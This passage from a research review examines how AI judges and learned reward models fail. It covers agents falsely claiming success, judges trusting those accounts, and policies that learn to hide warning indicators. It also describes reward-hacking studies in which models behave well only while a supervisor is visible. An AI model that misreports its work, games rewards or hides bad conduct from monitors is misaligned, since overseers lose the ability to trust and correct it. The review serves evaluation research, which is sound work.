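| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8% | 87.8% | 66.3% | 67.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 80.3% | 90.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.0% | 92.2% | 30.2% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% | 98.8% | 1.5% |

Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate judge, scoring 89.7 per cent on all runs and 69.7 per cent on the hard ones. Seven in ten of the hard runs were failures, so a judge that always answered "failure" would have done equally well on them. The average judge scored 52 per cent.

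Across all the judges, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one, and among the strongest judges by about two to one. The benchmark contains more failures than successes, but if judges erred equally often on both, the ratio would be only 1.3 to 1. In two-thirds of all errors, the judge passed a run that had stopped short of its goal. A few judges, such as GPT-5.2, were too strict instead.

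### The agent's account and the screen

The researchers changed one part of the input at a time to see what the verdicts depended on. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the first two.

| Change | Loss of accuracy | Verdicts that changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the reasoning and action text | 7.2 points | 22.7% | 15% | 8% |
| Remove only the reasoning | 1.8 points | 11.6% | 7% | 5% |
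| Choose different screenshots | under 0.5 points | 5–7% | about equal | about equal |

Rerunning the same judge on the same input, with some randomness in its answers, changed 6 to 9 per cent of verdicts. Choosing different screenshots therefore made no more difference than this random variation. *OSReward* concludes that the text drives the verdict, and that this is why a confident claim of success can mislead a judge.

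The comparison between text and pictures is uneven, though, because the researchers removed all the text but never all the screenshots. They replaced the last five screenshots with the last three, or with the first one and the last two, and in another test they varied the number from one to sixteen. The final screen was always included, and it may supply most of what a judge needs from the pictures. The text is also the only record of the earlier steps, so even an ideal judge would lose accuracy without it.

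Removing only the agent's reasoning is a better test of whether judges rely too much on the agent's account, because they could still see what it had done. For every seven verdicts that this made worse, it improved about five. The reasoning was misleading almost as often as it was helpful, although some of these changes were probably chance. The judges still passed too many failed runs, even though their prompt included a warning that the history "may incorrectly claim success or failure".

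*Gaming the Judge* (2026) rewrites only the agent's stated reasoning, leaving the screens and actions unchanged, and finds that judges then wrongly accept more failed runs. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) gives examples of misleading accounts that arise in ordinary work. An agent may report that it clicked a button when the click missed, or that it filled in a spreadsheet cell when it edited the one beside it.

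If judges were lenient only because of the agent's commentary, they should stop being lenient without it. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on recordings of people using computers, which included screenshots and actions but no written reasoning. Annotators recorded runs for pairs of similar instructions, and the researchers created failures by swapping the instructions within each pair. In one case, the instruction was to make a logo with a triangle, but the recording showed someone drawing a pentagon.

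Without tools, GPT-5.5 caught 80.7 per cent of the failures in the harder part of this benchmark but accepted only 56.4 per cent of the successful recordings, compared with 91.8 per cent of the successes in *OSReward*. This difference fits the idea that the commentary makes judges more willing to accept a run, but the tasks also differed. Qwen 3.5 9B accepted 91.2 per cent of the successful recordings and caught only 49.5 per cent of the failures, so a judge can be lenient without any commentary. It is less certain how lenient Qwen 3.5 9B is, because Lù and colleagues used a related Qwen model to help choose the hard cases.

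### How an error on the screen gets lost

An error message can't affect the verdict if it doesn't appear in the judge's input. *OSReward* has a category for errors that leave no trace in the final screens or in the agent's final report. In one example, a drawing task, the agent repeatedly failed to insert an image and then saved the file. The save hid the earlier errors, and the unfinished drawing passed as complete.

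Judges are more likely to overlook errors in long runs. When the researchers tested eight judges on OSWorld, a separate benchmark of desktop tasks, accuracy fell from 76 to 57 per cent on runs longer than 16 steps, and the share of failed runs that the judges marked as successful rose from 20 to 37 per cent. If an error message appears at step 8 of a 40-step run and the agent closes it, the judge will know about it only if the agent mentions it.

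*WindowsWorld* (2026) compared a judge with human annotators on 518 intermediate goals and found close agreement overall. The judge wrongly accepted some goals as complete when the history made an action look successful but another window hid the real state of the program. Some failures produce no visible sign. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* describes an agent that types the right formula but closes the spreadsheet before the file is saved, so every frame looks correct.

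Other errors appear in the screenshot but are too small to read, because many systems shrink screenshots to save memory. Shrinking a screenshot from 1,080 to 720 pixels high reduces a 12-pixel letter to 8 pixels, and shrinking it to 360 reduces the letter to 4. In *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that shrinking can hide small but decisive details, and list briefly visible dialogs among the changes that often decide whether a run succeeded.

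One judge receives only the instruction and a sequence of screens. To make room for sharper images, its developers discard large uniform areas of each frame and patches that have hardly changed since the last one they kept. A new error dialog should survive the second step because it changes the screen. The judge reached 84.7 per cent accuracy on the developers' own test, compared with 75.0 per cent for GPT-5.2, and it recognised completed tasks better at a height of 720 pixels than at 360. So a judge can do well without the agent's account if it is trained to read the screen.

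The judge in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) chose between runs using another model's written descriptions of what had happened on the screen. The paper examined 12 cases in which the judge chose the wrong run. In eight of them the descriptions were wrong, for example because the model had missed fine details in on-screen text, and zooming in made little difference. The judge also preferred runs with longer descriptions, even when a shorter run had succeeded.

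*CUARewardBench* (2025), a benchmark by the Youtu-Agent Team, gives the most detailed count of such mistakes. The team tested seven models on 272 labelled runs and analysed 53 errors by the best one, GLM-4.5V:

| Cause of the error | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning from correct facts | 19 | 35.8% |
| Misread screenshot | 16 | 30.2% |
| Misunderstood action | 9 | 17.0% |
| Lack of knowledge about the software | 8 | 15.1% |
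| No visible evidence either way | 1 | 1.9% |

In one case, the judge misread a screenshot and passed a run in which the agent had struck through a line of text but missed the last few characters. In another, the agent clicked "OK" in a dialog box, but the judge failed the run because it thought the agent had not confirmed. The judge inferred the agent's actions from successive screenshots, so these mistakes did not depend on a persuasive account by the agent. The sample is small and covers only one model from 2025, and none of the published examples involves an error message.

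*OSReward* comes closer to answering the question. On its hard runs, judges had the most trouble catching failures in which the agent had misread the screen, followed by failures in which it had clicked or typed the wrong thing. They caught faulty plans more easily because these show in the text. Misread screens include cases where the agent overlooked "error pop-ups". An agent that overlooks a pop-up will not mention it in its account, so a judge that relies on the account will probably overlook it too. But the benchmark does not report separate results for runs with a pop-up, so we cannot tell how often this happens.

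### Do judges ever give an error message too much weight?

AI judges sometimes rely on error messages. Under the judging prompt in *OSReward*, judges must fail any run permanently blocked by an outside obstacle, such as a login page or a network failure. Some agents met an obstacle, tried again and completed the task. A judge could mistake such a temporary obstacle for a permanent one, which would be substitution, but only 0.6 per cent of the judges' errors involved the rule about obstacles. The judge in *Interactive Reward Agent* made a similar mistake when it took playback controls as proof that a video was windowed.

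Written warnings can have a much larger effect. In the experiment with false robot logs, Zhao and Yang also tested a false line of good news on clips in which the robot was losing progress. Compared with a neutral line, it raised the rate at which correct verdicts became wrong by 9.5 percentage points for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 18.9 for Qwen3.7 Flash and 35.2 for GPT-6.1 Sol. The false bad news described earlier had a larger effect on all three judges. These judges therefore readily follow bad news when it arrives as text beside the pictures.

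This suggests that an error message may affect the judge more if the agent copies it into its log than if it appears only in a screenshot. The judge might fail a run over a logged error that the agent later fixed, or pass a run ruined by an error that appeared only in a screenshot. This inference combines results from two settings, since Zhao and Yang used robot clips and their log lines stated the answer outright. They also paired bad news and good news with different clips, which may explain part of the difference between the two effects.

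No published study appears to have tested computer-use judges by adding an error dialog to a screenshot, or removing one, while keeping the agent's actions and text the same. The evidence that these judges give on-screen errors too little weight is therefore indirect. It rests on their leniency, their dependence on text and their difficulty with failures that only the screen reveals.

Even so, the results limit how far the Seaquest finding carries over. The Seaquest reward model learned from labels that the score display matched exactly, so training pushed it towards relying on the display. Most of the judges in *OSReward* are prompted general-purpose models that were not trained on labels that error dialogs predicted. A visible warning is therefore not enough to cause substitution. Something must also lead the evaluator to use it, such as labels that correlate with the warning or instructions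 that mention it.

### Training a judge to catch false successes

*OSReward* also introduces two judges, called OS-Shepherd, trained to be less lenient. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used strong AI judges and kept only the runs on which almost all of those judges agreed. The smaller model started from Qwen3.5-9B and learned from about 97,000 examples, each with a verdict and the reasoning behind it. The researchers then briefly trained it with reinforcement learning on about 3,100 runs, mostly failures that looked like successes. A correct verdict earned 1 point, and a wrong one in the right format earned 0.1.

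| Judge | All runs: accuracy | All runs: failures caught | Hard runs: successes accepted | Hard runs: failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B before training | 76.7% | 59.9% | 97.7% | 14.1% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.1% | 86.0% | 66.3% | 57.6% |

The change matters to a developer who uses the judge to select successful runs for training. Based on the published percentages, about 35 per cent of the runs that the untrained model accepted were failures, compared with about 18 per cent for OS-Shepherd. Judging the whole benchmark cost about $1.36 with OS-Shepherd and $45 with GPT-5.5, a difference that adds up when reinforcement learning requires tens of thousands of verdicts.

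Much of OS-Shepherd's improvement on the hard runs came from being stricter. It caught about 86 more failures than the untrained model but wrongly rejected about 27 more successes. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of failures and successes judged correctly, rose from 55.9 to 61.9 per cent. The researchers found that the reinforcement learning stage changed which mistakes the model made more than how many. During that stage they trained only the language part of the model and left the image-processing part unchanged, so it could not have learned to pick out new visual details. A version with about four times as many parameters did only slightly better on the hard runs.

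OS-Shepherd also caught more failures on three benchmarks outside its training data, so it had not merely adapted to *OSReward*. But its training labels relied on agreement among judges that tend to make the same mistakes. If they all missed a small error dialog, the run would enter the training data as a success.

Training on labels also brings back the risk of substitution. About 41 per cent of the examples in the main training stage were failures. If error dialogs appear mostly in those runs, the model could learn to mark any run that shows one as a failure, even if the agent recovered. *OSReward* does not report whether this happened.

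Lee, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents*, tried to reduce the dependence on text. Their critic checks each action before the agent carries it out. They observed that earlier critics could approve a sensible stated intention even when the click was aimed at the wrong place. In training, they hid the stated intention in 30 per cent of the examples and marked the click's target with a red cross. With this critic, an agent based on Gemini 3 Flash completed 50.4 per cent of its tasks on average, up from 41.4 per cent. The critic also kept a summary of the agent's progress, so the gain is not due to the hidden text alone.

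### Judges that check for themselves, and newer models

A judge with tools can look for evidence instead of relying on five screenshots. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, built one that first inspects the program or recording, then writes a list of requirements and checks each one. It can enlarge part of a screenshot and, when it has access to the machine, read files and databases. The agent's report of success can prompt a check, but the judge doesn't accept it as evidence that a requirement was met.

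With Gemini 3 Flash as the underlying model, this method scored 70.4 per cent on *OSReward*'s hard runs, against 57.4 per cent for a single-pass judge using the same model. With Gemini 3.1 Pro it scored 73.1 per cent, higher than Claude Opus 4.8 in the original test. But most of those runs are failures, which favours strict judges, and the two systems had about the same balanced accuracy, at 69.2 and 69.7 per cent. The method rejected about 80 per cent of false reports of completion in tests on live machines.

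Sun and colleagues also found that giving a single-pass judge more of the final screenshots improved its accuracy on the hard runs but changed its accuracy on the full set little. This qualifies the earlier finding that the number of screenshots hardly matters. Extra screenshots may help mainly when the agent's account is misleading.

Claude Opus 4.8, the newest of the leading judges in *OSReward*, dates from May 2026, and *AgentHorizon* and *VeriCUA*, which both appeared in October, tested no newer models. The judges in Zhao and Yang's experiment, including GPT-6.1 Sol, are more recent, but they were tested on robot clips. The results give little reason to expect that newer models will stop relying on text, since GPT-6.1 Sol was the judge most affected by both kinds of false log line. However, when the prompt warned that the log might be inaccurate, the false good news changed only 1 of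 its 91 correct verdicts, compared with 32 without the warning. The judges in *OSReward* received a similar warning and were still lenient, perhaps because it was one sentence in a long prompt instead of coming directly before the claim.

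## What does a policy learn when the indicator carries the reward?

When an evaluator's scores train a policy, a shortcut that lowers the evaluator's accuracy on recorded clips by only a few points can determine what the robot does.

### What each mistake pays for

Suppose that a robot arm has to fetch a cup, and that before training it does one of four things, in the shares shown in the table below. Training raises the policy's average score but charges it for departing from its starting behaviour, a common precaution in training chatbots. For a single choice like this one, the best policy gives each behaviour a share proportional to

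starting share × exp(score / β)

where β sets the price of departing. The table uses invented starting shares and β = 0.2. Each evaluator gives one point to whatever it approves of and nothing to the rest, so approval multiplies a behaviour's weight by e⁵, or about 148. The sound evaluator approves of a clean fetch, complete substitution approves of any clip with no lit lamp in view, and sign reversal approves of a lit lamp.

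| What the arm does | Before training | Sound evaluator | Substitution | Sign reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches the cup cleanly | 5% | 89% | 19% | under 1% |
| Stands still | 20% | 2% | 75% | under 1% |
| Strikes the table, lamp hidden | 1% | under 1% | 4% | under 1% |
| Strikes the table, lamp in view | 74% | 9% | 2% | over 99% |

Under substitution, the three behaviours that show no lit lamp earn the same reward, so training keeps them in the same proportions to one another. The arm ends up mostly standing still because, at the start, it stood still four times as often as it fetched the cup. If it had begun by fetching the cup 60 per cent of the time, with the still and hidden shares unchanged, it would have ended up fetching it 74 per cent of the time. Substitution therefore does the most harm on hard tasks, where good work is rare at first and easier ways to keep the lamp dark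 are common. A real evaluator would probably also learn to mark down an arm that never moves, if its training clips included examples of one.

Sign reversal makes the collision the goal. In a milder form, the evaluator gives points for both progress and the alarm, so the policy gains by setting off the alarm whenever this adds more points than it loses in progress. In the earlier cup-fetching example, where the model scored alarm clips 0.62 points higher, the arm might still deliver the cup but brush against nearby objects on the way. Developers could easily miss this because the arm still completes the task.

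*RLVP* (2026) describes the same problem as the still arm's in software agents and calls it the "inaction trap". When every attempt at a task fails, a penalty for bad actions may be the only signal left, and the easiest way to avoid it is to stop acting. A reward for finishing the task keeps the agent working. The penalty in *RLVP* is a term in the reward, not a display, but an evaluator that reads only the lamp puts the policy in much the same position.

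Any evaluator that observes only part of the outcome has to give good conduct and hidden bad conduct the same reward. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) derives this limit for a program that checks mathematical proofs. The checker cannot distinguish a failed proof of a provable statement from a bluff about an unprovable one, so it has to reward both equally. Rewarding them differently would require knowing which statements are provable.

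A learner may have an incentive without acting on it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) calls an incentive "present" if a behaviour would improve performance, "revealed" if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and "pursued" if the learner does it. The incentive to hide the lamp is present once the evaluator relies on it. But an arm that never happens to block the lamp with its forearm cannot learn that doing so increases its reward. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) observes that most research on reward tampering concerns exploits that are already optimal, and examines whether the system finds them.

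### High accuracy, poor policies

Tien and colleagues measured what happens when a policy optimises a reward with faults that an accuracy test misses. None of their tasks had a warning display. They used the reaching task described earlier and two simulated care tasks, in which a robot feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on their arm.

They recorded an expert policy that took random actions anywhere from none to all of the time, which gave them good, middling and useless runs. They then compared every pair within sets of 40, 120 and 324 recordings, for 780, 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons. A program made each choice from the task's true reward, so the labels contained no human error. The researchers tested the reward models on 1,770 pairs from separate recordings and trained policies for a million steps. These are the results with the largest set:

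| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | True return: learned reward | True return: true reward | Success: learned reward | Success: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | −42.7 | −5.6 | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | −27.4 | 128.9 | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | −47.2 | 248.4 | 1% | 97% |

Reinforcement learning successfully optimized the learned rewards in all three tasks, since the bad policies scored higher on those rewards than the good ones. In feeding, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277 on that reward, while the policy trained on the true reward scored only 124 on it.

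With more comparisons, success in feeding rose from 6 to 44 to 60 per cent. The extra comparisons made almost no difference in scratching. In reaching, success rose from 4 to 10 per cent and accuracy on test pairs improved, but the true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

The feeding robot's reward should have depended on the distance between the spoon and the patient's mouth. In most recordings, though, the spoon approached from the front, so its position along a front-to-back line through the head predicted the reward nearly as well as that distance did. The learned reward used this position, so it kept rising as the spoon passed the mouth, and the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

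This resembles substitution because the learned rule worked on the recordings but failed in situations the policy reached during training. Unlike a lamp, which is only on or off, a position or a speed can go far beyond anything in the recordings. The reaching arm folded up and spun very fast because high speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the recordings. A lamp can add only a fixed amount to the learned reward at each step, so an error about a lamp should produce less extreme behaviour, although the policy can collect that amount at every step.

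Tien and colleagues then looked for conditions that made matters worse:

- **Irrelevant inputs.** In reaching, performance fell almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant features the reward model received. Removing them did not help in feeding, because the main fault there involved a relevant feature.
- **Noisy choices.** Policies got much worse while test accuracy stayed high. Some reward models with 99.5 per cent validation accuracy produced worse policies than others with 98.5 per cent.
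- **Missing information.** In a separate feeding comparison, success was 97 per cent when the reward model received data about the food and 4 per cent when it did not. The robot then brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food.

A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99 per cent of attempts without any data about the food. An evaluator may therefore need information that the policy does not, which matters when deciding whether to cover a warning lamp.

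Larger reward models did not reliably help. In one comparison, the larger of two models was closer to the true reward on the recordings but further from it in the situations the policy reached during training.

In the scratching task, removing irrelevant inputs, enlarging the model and adding comparisons all failed to produce a successful policy. Performance improved sharply when the researchers gave the reward model an extra input that showed whether the robot had just made a proper scratching motion. This input works like an accurate success light. It helped because it summed up a complicated movement that the network had failed to detect, and because the simulator set it from the motion itself.

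### Why a low test error cannot rule this out

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove two general results about this gap between test scores and behaviour. They measure the damage as regret, which is how far the policy's true return falls short of the best possible return. A low enough expected test error guarantees low regret even in the worst case, but for any fixed test error, however small, some realistic data distributions still allow high regret.

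The results are compatible because "low enough" depends on the data. Suppose the arm hides the lamp in 1 test clip out of 1,000. An evaluator that is wrong about 1 clip in 100 could be wrong about every one of those clips, and its average error would barely change. To guarantee that it is wrong about no more than a tenth of them, a developer would need an overall error of 1 in 10,000. If hiding the lamp were ten times rarer, the error would have to be ten times smaller. The policy can then make hiding the lamp its normal behaviour. Fluri and colleagues identify this change in what the evaluator sees, known as distributional shift, as the main source of the problem.

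They also show that similar problems persist when training penalises the policy for departing from its starting behaviour. The earlier formula may explain why. Suppose a policy fetches the cup cleanly 99.9 per cent of the time and hides a collision 0.1 per cent of the time, and a faulty evaluator scores the hidden collision one point higher than the clean fetch. The share of hidden collisions rises to 13 per cent with β = 0.2 and to 96 per cent with β = 0.1. A larger β would limit the effect of the fault, but it would also limit real improvement.

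Tien and colleagues tried a related precaution, penalising policies for entering situations not in the recordings. Performance got even worse, because the penalty came from another learned model and the policy exploited that too. They suspect other versions of the penalty could work. The theorem also shows only what can happen, not how often real training data are of the dangerous kind.

### When the policy reads the display

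A policy can also learn to follow a display directly. In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) trained language models in MoneyWorld, an artificial environment where the model could see a payoff such as a balance, a score or a dashboard of business targets. The trained models pursued the displayed payoff at the expense of the real task, even in kinds of task they had not seen in training. When the researchers changed the display to reward something else, the models pursued that instead. Models trained without the display stayed honest.

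The training tasks were about money and had no safety content. But when the dashboard rewarded an unsafe action, the trained models abandoned a safe action that they otherwise always took. They went back to the safe action when Che and Wu hid the dashboard. The effect appeared in models of several sizes and from several families.

The experiment rewrote and hid the display, so it is good evidence that the display caused the behaviour. It is weaker evidence about learned evaluators, because the policy, rather than an evaluator, reads the display, and the display shows a gain instead of a penalty. Still, the experiment suggests a further risk when a policy and its evaluator can see the same lamp. If the evaluator rewards an unlit lamp, the policy may learn to continue harmful conduct that no sensor detects as long as the lamp stays unlit.

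A policy may not need a display. OpenAI's Alignment Blog describes a test in which researchers trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of made-up documents. In one set, the grader preferred a certain feature, such as a style of programming, and another authority, such as EU law, required the opposite. The other set reversed these preferences. The difference between the copies' behaviour shows how far the model follows the grader rather than the other authority. In a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model, later versions followed the grader more.

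Nobody appears to have repeated the MoneyWorld experiment with a displayed penalty. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) comes closest with its Absent Supervisor task, one of a set of small grid puzzles adapted for language models. A short path to the goal crosses a forbidden square. The model loses points for crossing it only when a supervisor appears on the grid, but a hidden score deducts the points every time. The prompt describes the grid and the possible moves but not the rules.

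Before any training on the task, four language models took the short path whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the visible score and 13.4 on the hidden one. Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen2.5 models on the visible score. These models had shown no gap between the two scores before training. Afterwards, the largest scored about 40 on the visible score and about 25 on the hidden one, though its training stopped before it had fully converged. The estimated maximum for the visible score is also about 40, so this model must rarely have incurred the penalty. It had probably begun to take the long path when the supervisor was present and the short path otherwise.

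The supervisor would then be a sign, one the policy had learned to obey only while it was visible. But the supervisor's presence shows when a penalty applies, not that something has gone wrong, and the model cannot control whether the supervisor is there. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses the same design with office work, where skimming documents brings a visible penalty only if an auditor is watching.

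Another of these puzzles is closer to covering a lamp. In Tomato Watering, the visible reward counts tomato plants that look watered, and the model can use a bucket to make them all look watered. GPT-5-mini scored 13.3 on the visible measure and 3.4 on the true one. Çağatan and Zhao consider this consistent with exploiting how the plants look. But they did not train models on this puzzle, and the prompt did not explain the reward, so a model might have reached the bucket without trying to fool anything.

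Their results also suggest that behaviour alone is weak evidence of sign reversal. In a puzzle about crossing an island safely, the smaller models learned to head straight for the water, which ended the game. They seem to have mistaken the water for the goal, and every step lost a point, so a quick death scored better than a long, unsuccessful search. Drowning itself earned no reward. A policy that seeks out failure may do so only because failing early loses fewer points than continuing to try.

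### When a wrong reward still gives a good policy

Substitution does little harm if the policy can affect the indicator only through its conduct. In the invented clips from the first section, the lamp was lit in 90 per cent of bad clips and 10 per cent of good ones. If the evaluator takes off one point for a visible lit lamp, bad conduct loses 0.9 points on average and good conduct loses 0.1. The lamp is wrong in 10 per cent of clips, but good conduct still earns a higher reward on average, so the policy learns to behave well, though perhaps slowly.

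Good conduct gradually loses its advantage as the arm hides the lamp more often. When the arm hid the lamp in 36 of the 45 bad clips where it was lit, the average penalty for bad conduct fell to 0.18 points. Good conduct then scored only 0.08 points higher, down from 0.8, and a small saving of time or energy could outweigh that. If the arm hid the lamp in more than 40 of the 45 clips, striking the table would score better than working carefully.

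The earlier experiments fit this condition. In the grid game of Michaud and colleagues, the policy could make a goal disappear only by reaching it, whereas the NetHack policies could produce the Oracle's symbol by hallucinating. Tien and colleagues found a milder case in HalfCheetah, a simulated running task whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. The reward model received the speed directly, and its reward roughly matched the true one when it was trained on the two larger sets of comparisons.

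An exploit also does less damage if it works in only a few places. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compared two ways of rewarding a model for writing programs. One used a standard set of tests that always accepts certain wrong programs, and the other added stricter tests. On held-out tasks, the average effect of the weaker tests was small enough to count as no worse by the study's standard. The errors in such tests differ from task to task, so there may be no single trick worth learning. Covering a warning lamp, by contrast, would work in every task the arm performs.

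The most surprising counter-evidence comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed set of recordings without trying anything itself. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 policies, many of them with the true reward replaced by zero, random numbers or its own negative. On several sets of recordings of the one-legged robot Hopper, the policies trained on these wrong rewards often did better than the behaviour in the recordings, and a few did better than policies trained on the true reward.

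Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the pessimism of offline methods, which treat situations missing from the recordings as bad. The recordings can also favour good conduct, because many end when something goes wrong. Hopper's recordings stop when it falls, so a policy that tries to stay in recorded situations for as long as possible has to stay upright, whatever the reward. The researchers prove that with enough pessimism and suitably favourable recordings, the policy will be close to the best one for any reward in a given set, even if that set doesn't include the true reward.

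The protection disappears without favourable recordings. HalfCheetah's recordings all last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't indicate their quality, and policies trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than copying the recordings. The reward also mattered more when the recordings contained many ways to survive. CQL, a common offline method, failed almost completely with wrong rewards on the recordings of a two-legged walker.

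A negated reward is wrong about everything, so it is a harsher test than an evaluator with the wrong sign on one lamp. If operators stop the arm after every collision, an offline policy might avoid collisions even though its evaluator scores the lamp as good. A policy that learns by trial and error lacks this protection because it keeps producing behaviour that nobody has recorded.

Li and colleagues caution that recordings can also favour the wrong behaviour. If operators stop the arm only when they see a red light, bad runs in which the light is hidden will last longer than other bad runs, and the same pessimism could teach the policy to hide the light.

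## How can an evaluator be tested for this, and is it known how often it happens?

Developers can look for substitution and sign reversal before they train a policy on an evaluator's scores. A full test has six steps:

1. List the indicators in the observation.
2. Measure how each indicator goes with the label.
3. Map which parts of the observation affect the score.
4. Edit an indicator and leave the conduct alone.
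5. Edit the conduct and leave the indicator alone.
6. Check a policy trained on the scores.

Steps 1 to 3 take little effort and narrow the search, but only the edits can show that the evaluator uses a warning. The policy check shows whether this changes what the robot does.

### Finding the suspects

For the Franka arm, the list would start with the lights on its base, followed by any alarm text on the video, any log lines supplied with it, and an operator's hand reaching for the stop button. Such a list includes only what somebody thought of. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched more systematically through ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each class, software picked out ten patterns in a classifier's internal activity, and a person marked those that responded to something other than the object, such as a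 bird feeder in the hummingbird class. The marking took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total.

The tester then counts how often each sign appears with each label. Counting separately for each stage of the task is best, because pooling the stages in the cup-fetching example reversed the correlation. These counts describe the training data, not the model, and they are of little use for a prompted judge, which was not trained on those labels.

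Heat maps can direct attention to a display, as they did to the score in Seaquest, but people easily read too much into them. In Breakout, maps of a game-playing policy highlighted the tunnel the ball had opened through the bricks, which seemed to support a popular belief that such policies learn to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues tested this by moving the bricks sideways, expecting the highlight to move with the tunnel if the belief was right. The highlight grew weaker when the tunnel moved left and stronger when it moved right, so the map had depended partly on the tunnel's location.

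Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested post hoc explanation methods on classifiers with a known fault. They trained the classifiers on X-rays and on dog photographs, after adding a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images in one class. To confirm the fault, they added the same signal to other images and counted how often the classifier changed its answer to that class. They treated a classifier as relying on the signal if its answer changed more than 85 per cent of the time, and as normal if it changed less than 10 per cent of the time.

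The maps revealed reliance on a visible tag when the tester already knew to look for it. They were less effective for the blurred background, and they sometimes wrongly suggested that a normal classifier relied on a signal. The researchers also asked 200 people to judge classifiers using several explanation methods. None helped people who had not heard about the signal. Among those who had, only a method that tests for a named concept helped, and only for visible signals. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this and argues that some methods may detect unknown signals. A warning lamp is the easier case because it is visible and the tester already knows to check for it, but a map that highlights the lamp could still be a false alarm.

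### Editing the warning, then the conduct

Suppose that a tester prepares four versions of each clip, with good or bad conduct and with the warning off or on. These are the average scores in an invented example:

| | Warning off | Warning on | Effect of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good conduct | 2.0 | 0.2 | −1.8 |
| Bad conduct | 1.4 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| Effect of bad conduct | −0.6 | −0.8 | |

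Bad conduct lowers the score by 0.7 on average, and the warning lowers it by 1.9. The evaluator correctly penalizes both but gives the warning far more weight, which is partial substitution. Bad conduct with the warning lamp off scores 1.2 points higher than good conduct with it on. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap gives a predicted probability of 77 per cent that people would prefer the bad clip.

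An ordinary accuracy test would hardly detect the evaluator's reliance on the warning lamp. Suppose the lamp is right in 95 per cent of both good and bad clips, and every clip gets the average score for its type. If the tester draws one good and one bad clip at random, the evaluator ranks them wrongly only when the lamp is lit in the good clip and dark in the bad one, which happens in 5 per cent of 5 per cent of pairs, or 1 in 400. Yet a policy that hides the lamp raises the score of a collision from −0.6 to 1.4. The advantage of working carefully over causing a collision then shrinks from the usual 2.6 points to 0.6.

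Looking at each row matters because an average can hide a sign reversal. If the warning raised the score of bad conduct by 1 point but lowered that of good conduct by 3, the average effect would be a 1-point drop, which would look like mild substitution.

The tester should choose clips that show the conduct clearly, since even a sound evaluator should rely on the lamp when a collision happens out of view. The tester should also run prompted judges more than once on the same unedited clip, because their verdicts sometimes vary between runs.

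For evaluators that compare two answers instead of scoring one, *DynaCF* (2026) edits surface features of the preferred answer, leaves the other answer alone, and records how much the preferred answer's lead changes and whether the preference flips. *RewardExplainer* (2026) adds a feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. It treats success in both directions as stronger evidence than success in one. The equivalent test for a lamp is to light it in some clips and darken it in others.

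Editing the arm's conduct is usually harder than editing the lamp. In a simulator, the tester can change the arm's path and leave the lamp as it was. With a real arm, the tester may have to disconnect the lamp and stage a collision. This edit is worth the effort because it also shows whether the evaluator uses the image at all. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that access to the image improved judges' accuracy by less than 3 per cent on one benchmark and less than 5 per cent on another. If neither edit changes the score, the evaluator is probably not using the image, and the lamp's lack of effect is no reason to trust it.

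Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran a similar four-cell test on five text reward models in *One Bias After Another*. The answers were right or wrong, and either direct or hedged with words such as "I'm not entirely sure". All five models scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. When the right answer contained a hedge, their accuracy in choosing it fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. Unlike a warning lamp, a hedge is part of the answer. It should raise the score of a wrong answer and slightly lower the score of a right one, so a single average effect across both would have been meaningless.

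### When the edit itself moves the score

A lamp pasted into a video may have a hard edge or cast no glow on the table, and the evaluator might react to that instead of the warning. Atrey and colleagues call an edit a "distortion" if it changes the pixels without changing anything in the game, and "fat-hand" if it changes something else that matters. A grey square over the lamp is a distortion. Disabling the safety controller to keep the lamp dark would be fat-hand if it also made the arm move differently.

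They solved this by changing the game's internal state and letting the game draw the new picture. A tester can do the same with a simulated robot, or wire the lamp to a separate switch if the robot is real.

Another way to test an evaluator is to find natural exceptions. Neuhaus and colleagues collected real photographs that showed only the misleading feature, and classifiers labeled pictures of bird feeders "hummingbird" even when no hummingbird was present. A test for the arm could use clips in which the light turned red because the controller had lost communication. These clips need no retouching, but they may differ from other clips in more than the color of the light.

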